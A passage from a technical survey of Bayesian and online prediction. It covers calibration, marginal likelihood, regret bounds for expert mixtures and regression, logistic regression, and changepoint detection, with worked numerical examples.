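where $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecaster whose joint distribution matches the source passes with probability 1. So do some poor forecasters. If it rains every second day, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated. Dawid therefore also required calibration on subsets of days, provided that the rule for choosing them uses only information available before each outcome. Choosing the odd days exposes the constant forecast. In 1985 he proved that if two series of forecasts are calibrated on sufficiently many such subsets, they must eventually agree with each other.

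For a finite record, one can compare the total error with its expected size. Suppose a meteorologist gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 60 of them. The sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 21, so the standardized error is $(60-70)/\sqrt{21} = -2.18$, and a good forecaster would be at least this far off about 3% of the time. The calculation uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. Dawid and Vovk note that it is approximately valid whatever joint distribution the forecasts came from. Most significance levels lack this property because they depend on the probabilities of outcome sequences that did not occur.

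### The marginal likelihood as a score

One compares two systems by their total log losses. If both are Bayesian, the difference is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which already includes the penalty for extra parameters. For example, one system may assume a fair coin and the other a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior. If 520 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the best bias in hindsight has a loss only 1.2 bits below the fair coin's, but learning the bias adds 4.7 bits, so the fair coin's total is 3.5 bits lower. With 560 heads, the best bias improves on the fair coin by 10.4 bits, and the unknown-bias system's total is 5.7 bits lower. Gideon Schwarz's *Bayesian information criterion* of 1978 approximates this comparison using only the fit and the $(d/2)\ln n$ penalty, leaving out the prior.

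The marginal likelihood is also a form of cross-validation. Leave-$p$-out cross-validation trains a model on all but $p$ observations, scores its predictions of those $p$, and averages the scores over every way of choosing them. Fong and Holmes prove that when the order of the observations carries no information, the log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages for $p$ from 1 to $n$. The total score for predicting the observations one at a time is the same in every order, so it equals the average over all orders, in which the model predicts each observation from every possible subset of the others.

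For the stream 1, 1, 0, 1 under Laplace's rule, leaving out all four observations gives an average loss of 0.693 nats per prediction. Leaving out three gives 0.752, leaving out two gives 0.765, and leaving out one gives 0.785. These four averages sum to 2.996 nats, or $\ln 20$, which is the negative log of 1/20, the probability the rule assigns to the stream.

This decomposition also shows what critics dislike about the marginal likelihood. The leave-everything-out term scores the prior alone. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. Their experiment with a constant, a line and a parabola closely matches the Clarke–Barron constant. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times wider, which should lower the log marginal likelihood by $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats per coefficient.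 It fell by 4.55 nats for the line, which has one such coefficient, and by 9.13 nats for the parabola, which has two. An even wider prior would have lowered it further.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. When someone compresses a file, bad early forecasts make the compressed file longer, so they should count. A scientist who picked a wide prior out of caution and wants to know whether the relationship is a straight line has reason to object to counting them. For such cases, Fong and Holmes recommend their warm-up method and suggest reporting the warm-up score separately, as an evaluation of the prior.

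### When forecasts merge

As long as the prior is not too extreme, its influence on the forecasts themselves soon fades. After 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule gives the next head probability 0.7495 and the add-half rule 0.7498. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such agreement in 1962. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two forecasters' probability distributions over infinite streams, and suppose that every event with positive probability under $Q$ also has positive probability under $P$. Then, with probability 1 under $Q$,

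$$\sup_A \big|P(A \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n)\big| \to 0 ,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events, including those that concern the entire future of the stream. The proof uses the likelihood ratio $Q(x_1,\ldots,x_n)/P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$, which is a test martingale under $P$. Under the theorem's condition, it settles down to a finite positive limit with probability 1 under $Q$. After that, new observations hardly change it, so the two forecasters must be giving them nearly the same probabilities.

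The condition can fail even when forecasts of the next toss converge. Suppose $Q$ gives probability 1 to the coin being fair and $P$ has a uniform prior on the bias. If the coin is fair, $P$'s forecast for the next toss approaches ½, which is $Q$'s forecast. But after any number of tosses, $P$ still gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly ½, while $Q$ gives it probability 1. If $P$ instead puts half its prior weight on a bias of exactly ½, the condition holds and the forecasts merge completely. Its total extra loss compared with $Q$ is then at most one bit.

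For next-step forecasts, prior weight near the truth is enough. Sancetta (2012), in *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, bounds the expected extra loss over $n$ rounds by

$$\delta - \ln w(B_\delta),$$

where $w(B_\delta)$ is the prior weight on parameter values whose own expected extra loss over those rounds is at most $\delta$. One may choose whichever $\delta$ gives the smallest bound. For a coin it grows like $\ln n$, so the average extra loss per toss goes to zero. Sancetta adds that having prior weight in every such neighborhood does not guarantee that the posterior will concentrate on the true parameter value.

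Blackwell and Dubins's guarantee covers only streams that are possible under $Q$. Suppose two forecasters both believe that a coin's probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. One gives each value a prior weight of ½, and the other gives 0.2 a weight of 0.9. Each is certain that their forecasts will merge. But if the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time, both posteriors equal the priors again, and the forecasts for heads are 0.5 and 0.26.

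## Guarantees for arbitrary data, 1990–2020

Most models are wrong in some way, as were those of the two forecasters facing a fair coin. From the late 1980s, computer scientists looked for guarantees that hold for any data stream, even one chosen by an adversary who sees each forecast before picking the outcome. No forecaster can guarantee a small total loss against such an adversary, so the aim is a small regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best predictor in a given set, chosen in hindsight.

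Researchers call these predictors *experts*. An expert can be a parameter value, a program or a weather service. In *Competitive On-Line Linear Regression*, Vovk (1997) credits DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman with a 1988 analysis of this kind for Bayesian mixtures. His own more general method followed in 1990.

### Exponential weights

Suppose $N$ experts each announce a forecast every round. *Exponential weights* keeps a weight for each expert, multiplies it by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ after each outcome, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Under log loss, an expert who gave the outcome probability $p$ has loss $-\ln p$, so with $\eta = 1$ the factor is $p$, the expert's likelihood, and the update is Bayes' rule.

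Zhdanov and Vovk (2009) point out in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* that, unlike in ordinary Bayesian learning, the experts need not follow any strategy. For example, an expert can be a person who makes up a probability every morning.

The guarantee takes two lines. Let $L_i$ be expert $i$'s total loss, and give every expert the same initial weight. Then

$$Z_n = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-L_i} \;\ge\; \frac1N\, e^{-L_{\text{best}}},$$

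$$-\ln Z_n \;\le\; L_{\text{best}} + \ln N .$$

With 1,000 experts, the total regret is at most 6.9 nats, regardless of the number of rounds. Doubling the number of experts raises this bound by one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

Small regret does not ensure good predictions if all the experts are poor. Suppose one expert always gives heads probability 0.2, the other always gives it 0.8, and heads and tails alternate. Starting with equal weights, the Bayesian forecaster loses 0.693 + 1.139 = 1.833 nats over each pair of tosses. Each expert loses the same amount, so the regret is zero after every pair. A forecaster who always gives heads probability ½ loses only 1.386 nats per pair.

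The bound is also useless for infinitely many experts, such as all possible biases of a coin. One remedy is to use a finite grid of experts instead. Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022) show in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* that if every expert's forecasts stay within $\alpha$ of those of one of $N$ grid experts, a Bayesian mixture of slightly smoothed grid experts has regret at most $2\alpha n + \ln N$ over $n$ outcomes. For 1,000 tosses and a grid of 500 biases with $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is 8.2 nats. Laplace's rule needs no grid, and its regret over 1,000 tosses is at most 6.9 nats.

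### A lemma for any set of experts

Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, handle infinite sets directly. Let $Q$ be any distribution over parameter values, and let $L_Q$ be the expected total loss of someone who draws one value from $Q$ and uses it for the whole stream. Their lemma states that on every stream

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} \le L_Q + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \int Q(\theta)\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{\pi_0(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

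The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, measures how far $Q$ is from the prior. It is zero if they are equal and infinite if $Q$ puts weight where the prior has none.

To prove the lemma, write Bayes' rule for the whole stream at once:

$$\frac{p(x_1,\ldots,x_n\mid\theta)}{Z_n} = \frac{\pi_n(\theta)}{\pi_0(\theta)} .$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over $Q$ gives

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} - L_Q = \int Q(\theta)\ln\frac{\pi_n(\theta)}{\pi_0(\theta)}\,d\theta = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_0) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_n).$$

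A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only raise the right-hand side. The proof doesn't depend on how the data arose.

If $Q$ puts all its weight on one of $N$ equally weighted experts, its divergence from the prior is $\ln N$, as before. For the two-bias coin after two heads, putting all of $Q$'s weight on the 0.8 bias gives a bound of 0.446 + 0.693 = 1.139 nats. The actual loss was 1.079 nats, and the difference of 0.06 is $-\ln 0.941$, the term that the proof drops.

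Kakade and Ng acknowledge that Freund and colleagues had a very similar result for finite sets in 1997. Banerjee (2006), in *On Bayesian Bounds*, derives the lemma from a general inequality,

$$E_Q[\varphi] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln E_P[e^{\varphi}],$$

by letting $P$ be the prior and $\varphi$ be minus the total loss. With another choice of $\varphi$, the same inequality gives the PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the error of a classifier trained on a random sample.

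### What it costs to learn ten coefficients

The lemma uses $Q$ only in the analysis. The forecaster never has to know it, so one can choose whichever $Q$ gives the best bound. Kakade and Ng use this for models in which each outcome comes with $d$ inputs $x_t$ and the likelihood depends on the coefficients $\theta$ only through $z = x_t^\top\theta$. Two examples are linear regression and *logistic regression*, where a yes-or-no label is "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

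They assume that each input vector has length at most 1, that the prior is $N(0, \nu^2 I)$, and that the second derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is at most $c$. The value of $c$ is $1/\sigma^2$ for linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and ¼ for logistic regression.

Let $\theta^*$ be the coefficients to compete with. Putting all of $Q$ on $\theta^*$ would make the divergence infinite, because a continuous prior gives a single point no weight. Kakade and Ng spread $Q$ out a little, as $N(\theta^*, \varepsilon^2 I)$. This has two costs:

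- The average loss rises by at most $nc\varepsilon^2/2$ over $n$ rounds, because $z$ now varies with variance at most $\varepsilon^2$.
- The divergence from the prior is $d\ln(\nu/\varepsilon) + (\|\theta^*\|^2 + d\varepsilon^2)/(2\nu^2) - d/2$.

A wide $Q$ predicts badly and a narrow one is far from the prior. The best compromise is $\varepsilon^2 = d\nu^2/(d + nc\nu^2)$, and most of the terms then cancel:

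$$L_{\text{Bayes}} \le L_{\theta^*} + \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{2\nu^2} + \frac d2\ln\left(1 + \frac{nc\nu^2}{d}\right).$$

For 10 coefficients, 10,000 rounds, $c = \nu = 1$ and a $\theta^*$ of length 3, the penalty for length is 4.5 nats and the logarithmic term is 34.5 nats, so the regret is at most about 39 nats, or 0.004 nats per round. The bound grows like $(d/2)\ln n$, as redundancy does, but it holds for every data stream that meets the conditions on the inputs.

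For linear regression with normal noise, one can replace the inequality with an equation. Zhdanov and Vovk prove that

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} = \min_\theta\left(L_\theta + \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\nu^2}\right) + \frac12\ln\det\left(I + \frac{\nu^2}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^n x_t x_t^\top\right).$$

The earlier example, with prior $N(0,4)$, noise variance 1 and observations 2 and 1, is the special case with a single input that always equals 1. The minimum is 2.338 nats, at $\theta = 1.333$, and the second term is $\tfrac12\ln 9 = 1.099$ nats. Their sum, 3.437 nats, equals the total loss from the Kalman-style recursion.

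The second term does not depend on the outcomes, and Kakade and Ng use this to show that no forecaster can do better in the worst case. Let $\sigma = \nu = 1$, with one input that always equals 1. The Bayesian loss then exceeds the penalized minimum by exactly $\tfrac12\ln(1+n)$ on every stream. As with Shtarkov's code, any other forecaster must give some stream a lower probability density than the Bayesian forecaster does, and so loses more on that stream. With $d$ inputs, an adversary can make one input nonzero at a time. This splits the task into $d$ separate problems and gives a lower bound of $(d/2)\ln(1+\lfloor n/d\rfloor)$ on the worst-case excess. For 10 inputs and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 34.5 nats, the same as the logarithmic term in the upper bound.

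### What a single estimate loses

Averaging over a posterior can take a lot of computation, so many people predict with the most probable parameter value instead, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. In linear regression this is ridge regression. It gives the same central forecast as the Bayesian predictor, but its forecast variance is always the noise variance, as if the coefficients were certain.

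Kakade and Ng's guarantees for MAP prediction are much weaker. With $\sigma = \nu = 1$ and a loss of half the squared error, ridge regression loses at most

$$2L_{\theta^*} + \|\theta^*\|^2 + d\ln(1 + n/d).$$

For logistic regression, the factor on $L_{\theta^*}$ is 4, and the prior must have $\nu \le 0.5$. A factor weakens the guarantee far more than an added constant does. If the best coefficients have a total loss of 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, even a factor of 2 allows an extra loss of 3,000, compared with an extra 39 for the Bayesian forecaster.

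Kakade and Ng give an example of such damage. For $n$ rounds, the single input equals $1/\sqrt n$ and the outcome is 1. In one final round, the input is 1 and the outcome is 0. With $n = 10{,}000$, the input is 0.01 in the first $n$ rounds, and ridge regression raises its coefficient to 50 by the end of them. It therefore forecasts 50 in the final round, and its loss on that round alone is 1,250.

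| Predictor | First 10,000 rounds | Last round | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2,500 | 1,250 | – | 3,750 |
| Bayesian regression | 2,500 | 834 | – | 3,334 |
| Best penalized coefficient, 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 | 556 | 3,333 |

The table leaves out a constant that every log loss contains. The Bayesian forecaster also forecasts 50 in the last round, but with variance 1.5 instead of 1, so the error adds a third less to its loss. Its total loss exceeds the penalized minimum by only 0.55 nats, whereas ridge regression's exceeds it by $n/24$.

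Without the penalty, the best coefficient is 50, with a loss of 2,500. Even the Bayesian forecaster then has a regret of 834, because a prior with standard deviation 1 gives almost no weight to coefficients near 50.

Ridge regression does better on any single infinite sequence of data. Zhdanov and Vovk show that if the inputs are bounded and no choice of coefficients has finite total error, the ratio of ridge regression's loss to the penalized minimum tends to 1. This result does not apply to Kakade and Ng's example because the inputs there change with $n$.

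### Mixable losses

Many forecasters have to announce a number, and their loss is the squared or absolute error. Exponential weights still apply, but the forecaster now has to turn a weighted set of forecasts into a single one. Vovk found the condition under which this loses nothing. A loss $\ell$ is *$\eta$-mixable* if, for every distribution $\pi$ over forecasts, there is one forecast $z_\pi$ such that

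$$e^{-\eta\,\ell(z_\pi,\,y)} \ge E_{z\sim\pi}\big[e^{-\eta\,\ell(z,\,y)}\big] \quad\text{for every outcome } y .$$

For log loss and $\eta = 1$, the average of the probabilities satisfies this with equality.

Vovk's *aggregating algorithm* updates the experts by exponential weights and announces $z_\pi$ each round. Each right-hand side is the factor by which the experts' total weight shrinks before rescaling. Multiplying the inequalities over all rounds gives

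$$e^{-\eta L} \ge \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\eta L_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L \le L_{\text{best}} + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

With log loss and $\eta = 1$, the aggregating algorithm is Bayesian prediction. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) states that no strategy can guarantee this bound if the loss is not $\eta$-mixable.

Suppose two equally weighted experts forecast 0 and 1, and the outcome will be 0 or 1. The natural compromise is ½. With squared error and $\eta = 2$, the left-hand side of the condition is $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ and the right-hand side is $(1+e^{-2})/2 = 0.568$, so the compromise satisfies the condition. Squared error on this range is 2-mixable in general, and the regret is at most $\tfrac12\ln N$. With absolute error, the left-hand side is $e^{-\eta/2}$, which is below $(1+e^{-\eta})/2$ for every positive $\eta$, so absolute error is not mixable.

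If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, for example, any forecaster loses ½ per toss on average under absolute error. After $n$ tosses, the luckier of the two experts has lost about $0.4\sqrt n$ less than the forecaster on average, which is 40 less after 10,000 tosses. No method can avoid this gap. Under squared error, a forecaster who always predicts ½ does better than both experts on the same tosses, losing ¼ per toss while they lose about ½.

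For losses between 0 and 1 that are not mixable, a forecaster can follow an expert drawn at random according to the weights. Banerjee's version of the lemma then bounds the expected loss by

$$\frac{\eta L_Q + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_0)}{1 - e^{-\eta}} .$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ allows the loss to be 1.58 times that of the best expert. A smaller $\eta$ lowers this factor but slows learning. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, $\eta = 0.03$ keeps the regret, the excess over the best expert's loss, below about 307. Under log loss, the corresponding regret is at most 4.6 nats.

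### Linear regression with squared error

Vovk's 1997 paper applies the aggregating algorithm to linear regression, with squared error and outcomes between $-Y$ and $Y$. Azoury and Warmuth later gave another analysis, and the method is now known as the *Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster*. In each round it does the following:

1. Read the inputs $x_t$ and add $x_t x_t^\top$ to a matrix $A$, which starts at $aI$.
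2. Forecast $b^\top A^{-1}x_t$, where $b$ starts at zero.
3. Read the outcome $y_t$ and add $y_t x_t$ to $b$.

Ridge regression uses the same formula as the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth method but updates $A$ only after the forecast. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecast therefore equals ridge regression's forecast divided by $1 + x_t^\top A^{-1}x_t$, with $A$ taken before the update. The Bayesian forecaster multiplies the noise variance by the same factor to get the variance of its forecast. The factor is larger on an unfamiliar input, so the Bayesian forecast becomes wider and the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecast, which is a single number, moves toward zero. Vovk thanks Kostas Skouras and Philip Dawid for noticing that his method was not ridge regression.

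If no input exceeds $X$ in size, the forecaster's total squared error is at most

$$\min_\theta\big(L_\theta + a\|\theta\|^2\big) + dY^2\ln\left(1 + \frac{nX^2}{a}\right).$$

Squared error for outcomes in $[-Y, Y]$ is mixable with $\eta = 1/(2Y^2)$, and dividing $(d/2)\ln n$ by that $\eta$ gives $dY^2\ln n$ as the leading term of the regret bound. Vovk proves that no forecaster can guarantee a bound with a constant smaller than $d$ in this term. The forecaster doesn't need to know $Y$.

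He also gives a stream on which ridge regression does badly even if it cuts off its forecasts at $-1$ and 1. The outcomes alternate between 1 and $-1$, and each input is much larger than the one before. Suppose the first two inputs are 10 and 100 and $a = 1$. After a first outcome of 1, ridge regression forecasts 9.9 for the second round, cuts this to 1, and loses 4 when the outcome is $-1$. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecast is 0.1, which loses 1.2. If the inputs keep growing quickly, ridge regression loses about 4 per round and the other method loses about 1, which is close to the loss of the best fixed coefficient.

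Zhdanov and Vovk later proved a logarithmic bound for ridge regression with cut-off forecasts, but with $4Y^2$ in place of $Y^2$. Vovk's stream shows that no constant below about 2.16 would be enough.

### Unknown functions

Kakade, Seeger and Foster (2005), in *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*, extend the regression bound from lists of coefficients to whole functions. Their prior is a *Gaussian process*: the values of the unknown function at any list of inputs are jointly normal, with a chosen covariance $K(x, x')$ between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Usually $K$ is large for nearby inputs, so each observation is informative about the function close by. The bound is

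$$L_{\text{Bayes}} \le L_f + \tfrac12\|f\|_K^2 + \tfrac12\ln\det(I + cK),$$

where $K$ in the last term is the $n\times n$ matrix of covariances between the inputs so far. The norm $\|f\|_K$ is larger for functions that vary in ways the prior makes unlikely, and the bound covers only functions for which it is finite. With normal noise, the bound again becomes an equation if one minimizes over $f$.

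The growth rate of the regret depends on the inputs. Suppose $c = 1$ and each function value has prior variance 1. If the input is always the same, the last term is $\tfrac12\ln(1+n)$, or 4.6 nats after 10,000 rounds. If an adversary places the inputs so far apart that no observation helps predict another, the term is $(n/2)\ln 2$, or 3,466 nats after the same number of rounds, and the regret per round never falls. Kakade and colleagues find a case with an exponential covariance function in which the regret grows only like a power of $\ln n$.

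Their equation also applies to the version of Shtarkov's code that multiplies each likelihood by a function of the parameter. Kakade and colleagues use the prior density as that function and prove that, for regression with normal noise and a normal prior, the code gives exactly the Bayesian forecasts. So in this case the forecaster with the best worst-case guarantee doesn't need to know when the stream will end.

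### Logistic regression

Log loss is mixable whatever model produces the probabilities, so fast learning should be possible in logistic regression too. For years the standard methods did not achieve it. These methods are *proper*, meaning that in each round they predict with a single coefficient vector $\theta_t$ from the comparison set, which here contains all vectors of length at most $B$.

One such method, online gradient descent, takes a small step each round in the direction that would have reduced the last loss. Its regret is of order $B\sqrt n$. The online Newton step also uses the curvature of the loss, and its regret is of order $d\,e^B\ln n$. The factor $e^B$ appears because the loss is almost a straight line where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1; at $z = 10$, its second derivative is only 0.000045.

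In 2012 McMahan and Streeter asked whether a better dependence on $B$ was possible. Hazan and colleagues answered no in 2014 for proper methods, which predict with a single vector from the comparison set. The regret of such methods can be of order $\sqrt n$ once $B$ is of order $\ln n$. In *Logistic Regression*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) avoided this limit by averaging the probabilities over a posterior, so their predictions need not match those of any single vector in the set. They start from a uniform prior on the vectors of length at most $B$ and prove a regret bound of order $d\ln(Bn)$.

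The average of several logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Suppose a single coefficient is equally likely to be 1 or 10. At input 0.1 the average probability of "yes" is 0.628, as a coefficient of 5.2 would give. At input 1 the average is 0.866, which requires a coefficient of 1.9, so no single coefficient gives both forecasts. Averaging makes the forecast less extreme where a wrong answer would incur a large loss, much as Bayesian linear regression widens its variance.

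The comparison with proper methods is somewhat uneven. Shamir (2020), in *Logistic Regression Regret*, notes that Hazan and colleagues' forecaster must choose $\theta_t$ before seeing the inputs $x_t$, while a Bayesian forecaster sees them before forecasting. A forecaster who could choose a new coefficient after seeing each input could match the averaged forecasts in the example above.

Foster and colleagues observe that Kakade and Ng's theorem already implied the fast rate. With prior variance $B^2/d$, the penalty for length is at most $d/2$, and the regret is at most

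$$\frac d2 + \frac d2\ln\left(1 + \frac{nB^2}{4d^2}\right).$$

For 10 coefficients and 10,000 rounds, this is 44 nats with $B = 10$ and 67 nats with $B = 100$. Shamir proves that when there are few coefficients compared with rounds, no method can improve on the leading term $(d/2)\ln n$.

The obstacle is computation, since the average has no formula. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) gives up part of the guarantee for a practical algorithm called AIOLI. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, keep the full guarantee and compare the methods as follows, leaving out constants and, for computation, logarithmic factors:

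| Method | Regret | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | $B\sqrt n$ | $n$ |
| Online Newton step | $d\,e^B\ln n$ | $n$ |
| AIOLI | $dB\ln n$ | $nB^2$ |
| Posterior average, uniform prior (Foster and colleagues) | $d\ln(Bn)$ | $B^{18}n^{37}$ |
| Posterior average, normal prior (Di Gennaro and colleagues) | $d\ln(Bn)$ | $B^3n^5$ |

For a thousand rounds, $n^{37}$ is $10^{111}$, so no one could run the method with that guarantee. Di Gennaro and colleagues reduce this to $n^5$ by using a normal prior, which has no hard boundary and gives the log posterior at least a fixed curvature everywhere. This makes the posterior much easier to sample from. Even $n^5$ is $10^{15}$ for a thousand rounds, so in practice people use approximations to the posterior that take less computation.

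### Comparators far from the prior

All these bounds are weak for a comparator that the prior gives little weight, and infinite for one it rules out. They also compare the forecaster with a single predictor for the whole stream. Competing with a comparator that switches predictors partway requires a different prior.

For a coefficient vector, the penalty is $\|\theta^*\|^2/2\nu^2$. In the example with 10 coefficients and 10,000 rounds, the bound was 39 nats for a $\theta^*$ of length 3. For length 30 it is 485 nats. A wider prior costs much less than this:

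| Prior standard deviation | $\theta^*$ of length 3 | $\theta^*$ of length 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 nats | 485 nats |
| 10 | 58 nats | 62 nats |

A prior that is too narrow adds regret proportional to the squared length of the best coefficient vector, while one that is too wide adds regret that grows only logarithmically with the prior's width. A wide prior, or a prior on the variance as well, is therefore the better choice when the scale of the coefficients is uncertain. Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, show that a prior on the variance makes the forecaster more robust when the best coefficients are very large.

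A single prior width for all coefficients can also be wasteful. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, studies a yes-or-no outcome that depends on all past inputs, with a known limit $r_j$ on the coefficient of the input $j$ steps back. He gives each coefficient a normal prior with standard deviation $r_j$ and uses Kakade and Ng's lemma to show that each one adds at most $\tfrac12\ln(1 + n_j r_j^2)$ nats to the loss of a forecaster who knows the source, where $n_j$ is the number of rounds in which the coefficient is used. For a coefficient of at most 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.005 nats, whereas the usual $\tfrac12\ln n$ would be 4.6. A forecaster can therefore learn from an unlimited past with finite extra loss, as long as the limits have a finite sum.

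In logistic regression the best comparator can be infinitely long. If some direction $\theta$ separates all the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs, scaling it up always reduces the loss, and every bound in the table of methods grows without limit. Di Gennaro and colleagues show that the Bayesian forecaster performs well on such data. As the prior widens, its probability of "yes" approaches the share, measured by angle, of the directions separating the data so far that predict "yes". Once $B$ is large enough, the regret no longer depends on $B$ and grows with the logarithm of one over the margin, the gap between the two groups.

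In 2019, Gaillard and colleagues asked whether a forecaster for linear regression with squared error could do without either limit, on the length of $\theta^*$ or on the scale of the inputs. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) answer this question for outcomes between $-1$ and 1 in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*. With one input, they construct a forecaster whose regret is of order $\ln n$ against every coefficient at every scale. With two or more inputs, an adversary can force regret proportional to $n$ on any forecaster, even if the inputs are bounded, because the coefficients are unbounded. Regret can still grow more slowly than $n$ if each new input vector is random enough that the adversary cannot concentrate it on a few chosen values.

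## When the right parameter value changes, 1998–2026

A forecaster can do almost as well as the best fixed parameter value and still predict badly, because the value that best fits the whole stream may not fit any part of it well. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time for 1,000 tosses and 20% of the time for the next 1,000. Laplace's rule then gives heads a probability of about 0.5. The posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.011, so the forecaster is nearly certain that the parameter is close to 0.5, although it was 0.8 for the first half and 0.2 for the second.

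The forecast adjusts slowly because the gain shrinks. After $n$ tosses, the next one moves the forecast by only $1/(n+3)$ of the error, so after a jump the old tosses outweigh the new ones. In this example, the forecast takes about 11,000 tosses after the jump to fall to 0.25.

The random-walk drift in the Kalman filter is one way to keep the gain from vanishing. Three other methods work with almost any likelihood, and two of them allow for sudden jumps.

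### Forgetting old data

The simplest remedy is to raise the past likelihood to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 each round, before multiplying by the new one. An observation from $j$ rounds ago then has weight $\lambda^j$:

$$\pi_t(\theta) \propto \pi_0(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p(x_i\mid\theta)^{\lambda^{t-i}} .$$

With a *forgetting factor* $\lambda$, the weights add up to at most $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\lambda)$, which is the effective memory. When $\lambda = 0.99$, the effective memory is 100 observations, and an observation loses half its weight in 69 rounds.

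For a coin, the forecaster multiplies both counts by $\lambda$ and then adds the new toss. With a uniform prior, the forecast is Laplace's rule applied to the discounted counts.

For a normal mean, raising the whole belief to the power $\lambda$ leaves its mean unchanged and divides its variance by $\lambda$. The gain then settles at $1-\lambda$, which gives exponential smoothing again. In a regression with several coefficients, however, if some input is zero for 1,000 rounds, nothing offsets the repeated division, and at $\lambda = 0.99$ the variance of its coefficient grows by a factor of about 23,000. Keeping the original prior at full strength, as in the formula above, prevents this, because the belief then returns to the prior as old data lose weight.

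If the bias is constant, forgetting discards useful data. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the estimate is never more accurate than an ordinary average of 199 tosses, however long the stream. (The figure is 199 rather than 100 because the old tosses still help a little.) This adds about 0.0025 nats of loss per toss, or 25 nats over 10,000 tosses. The fixed posterior loses only about 4 nats in total from having to learn the bias.

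### A belief about the last change

Forgetting discounts old data at the same rate whether or not the parameter has changed. *Changepoint detection* instead estimates when the last change occurred, so that the forecaster can use all the data since then and none from before. Most earlier Bayesian methods for this problem analyzed a complete record after the fact. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gave an exact recursive method for streaming data. Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently arrived at the same kind of recursion that year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

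The method keeps a probability for every possible *run length* $r$, the number of observations since the last change. Each run length has its own posterior for the parameter, based only on the last $r$ observations. A *hazard function* $H$ gives the probability that a run of a given age ends. If the times between changes have a geometric distribution, the hazard is a constant $h$, and the average run lasts $1/h$ rounds.

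When $x_t$ arrives, the forecaster does the following:

1. For each run length $r$, compute $p(x_t \mid r)$, the probability that its posterior gave to $x_t$.
2. *Growth*: if the run continues, its length goes from $r$ to $r+1$. Multiply the weight of $r$ by $p(x_t\mid r)\,(1-h)$.
3. *Reset*: if the run ends, its length goes to 0. Add up weight $\times\; p(x_t\mid r)\times h$ over all $r$.
4. Divide the new weights by their sum, which is the probability that the forecaster gave to $x_t$.
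5. Update each continuing run's posterior with $x_t$, and give run length 0 the original prior.

The next forecast is the average of the forecasts under each run length, weighted by the run lengths' probabilities. For a coin with a uniform prior and $h = 0.1$, suppose the first toss is heads. The run continues with probability 0.9, and the forecast for heads is then 2/3. If the run ends, the forecast is 1/2. The weighted average is $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.1 \times 1/2 = 0.65$.

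With a constant hazard, the probability of run length 0 is $h$ after every observation, however surprising the observation is. Evidence of a change appears only later, when forecasts based on short runs become better than those based on long runs.

Each round adds one run length, so the work per round grows in proportion to the length of the stream. After 10,000 rounds, the forecaster has performed about 50 million run-length updates. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the tail of the run-length distribution once its total probability falls below a threshold such as $10^{-4}$. The average work per round is then on the order of the expected run length. The forecaster can also keep only the $K$ most probable run lengths.

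Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements from the drilling of a well, on three years of daily Dow Jones returns from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of British coal-mine explosions between 1851 and 1962. They had to change only the model of the observations, which used a normal mean for the well, a normal variance for the returns and an accident rate for the mines. In the well data, the run length dropped to zero where the mean visibly jumped. They judged the results from plots and did not compare predictive scores with another method. Later researchers have kept the recursion and replaced the model inside it, as *BLAST* (2025) does for streams of images.

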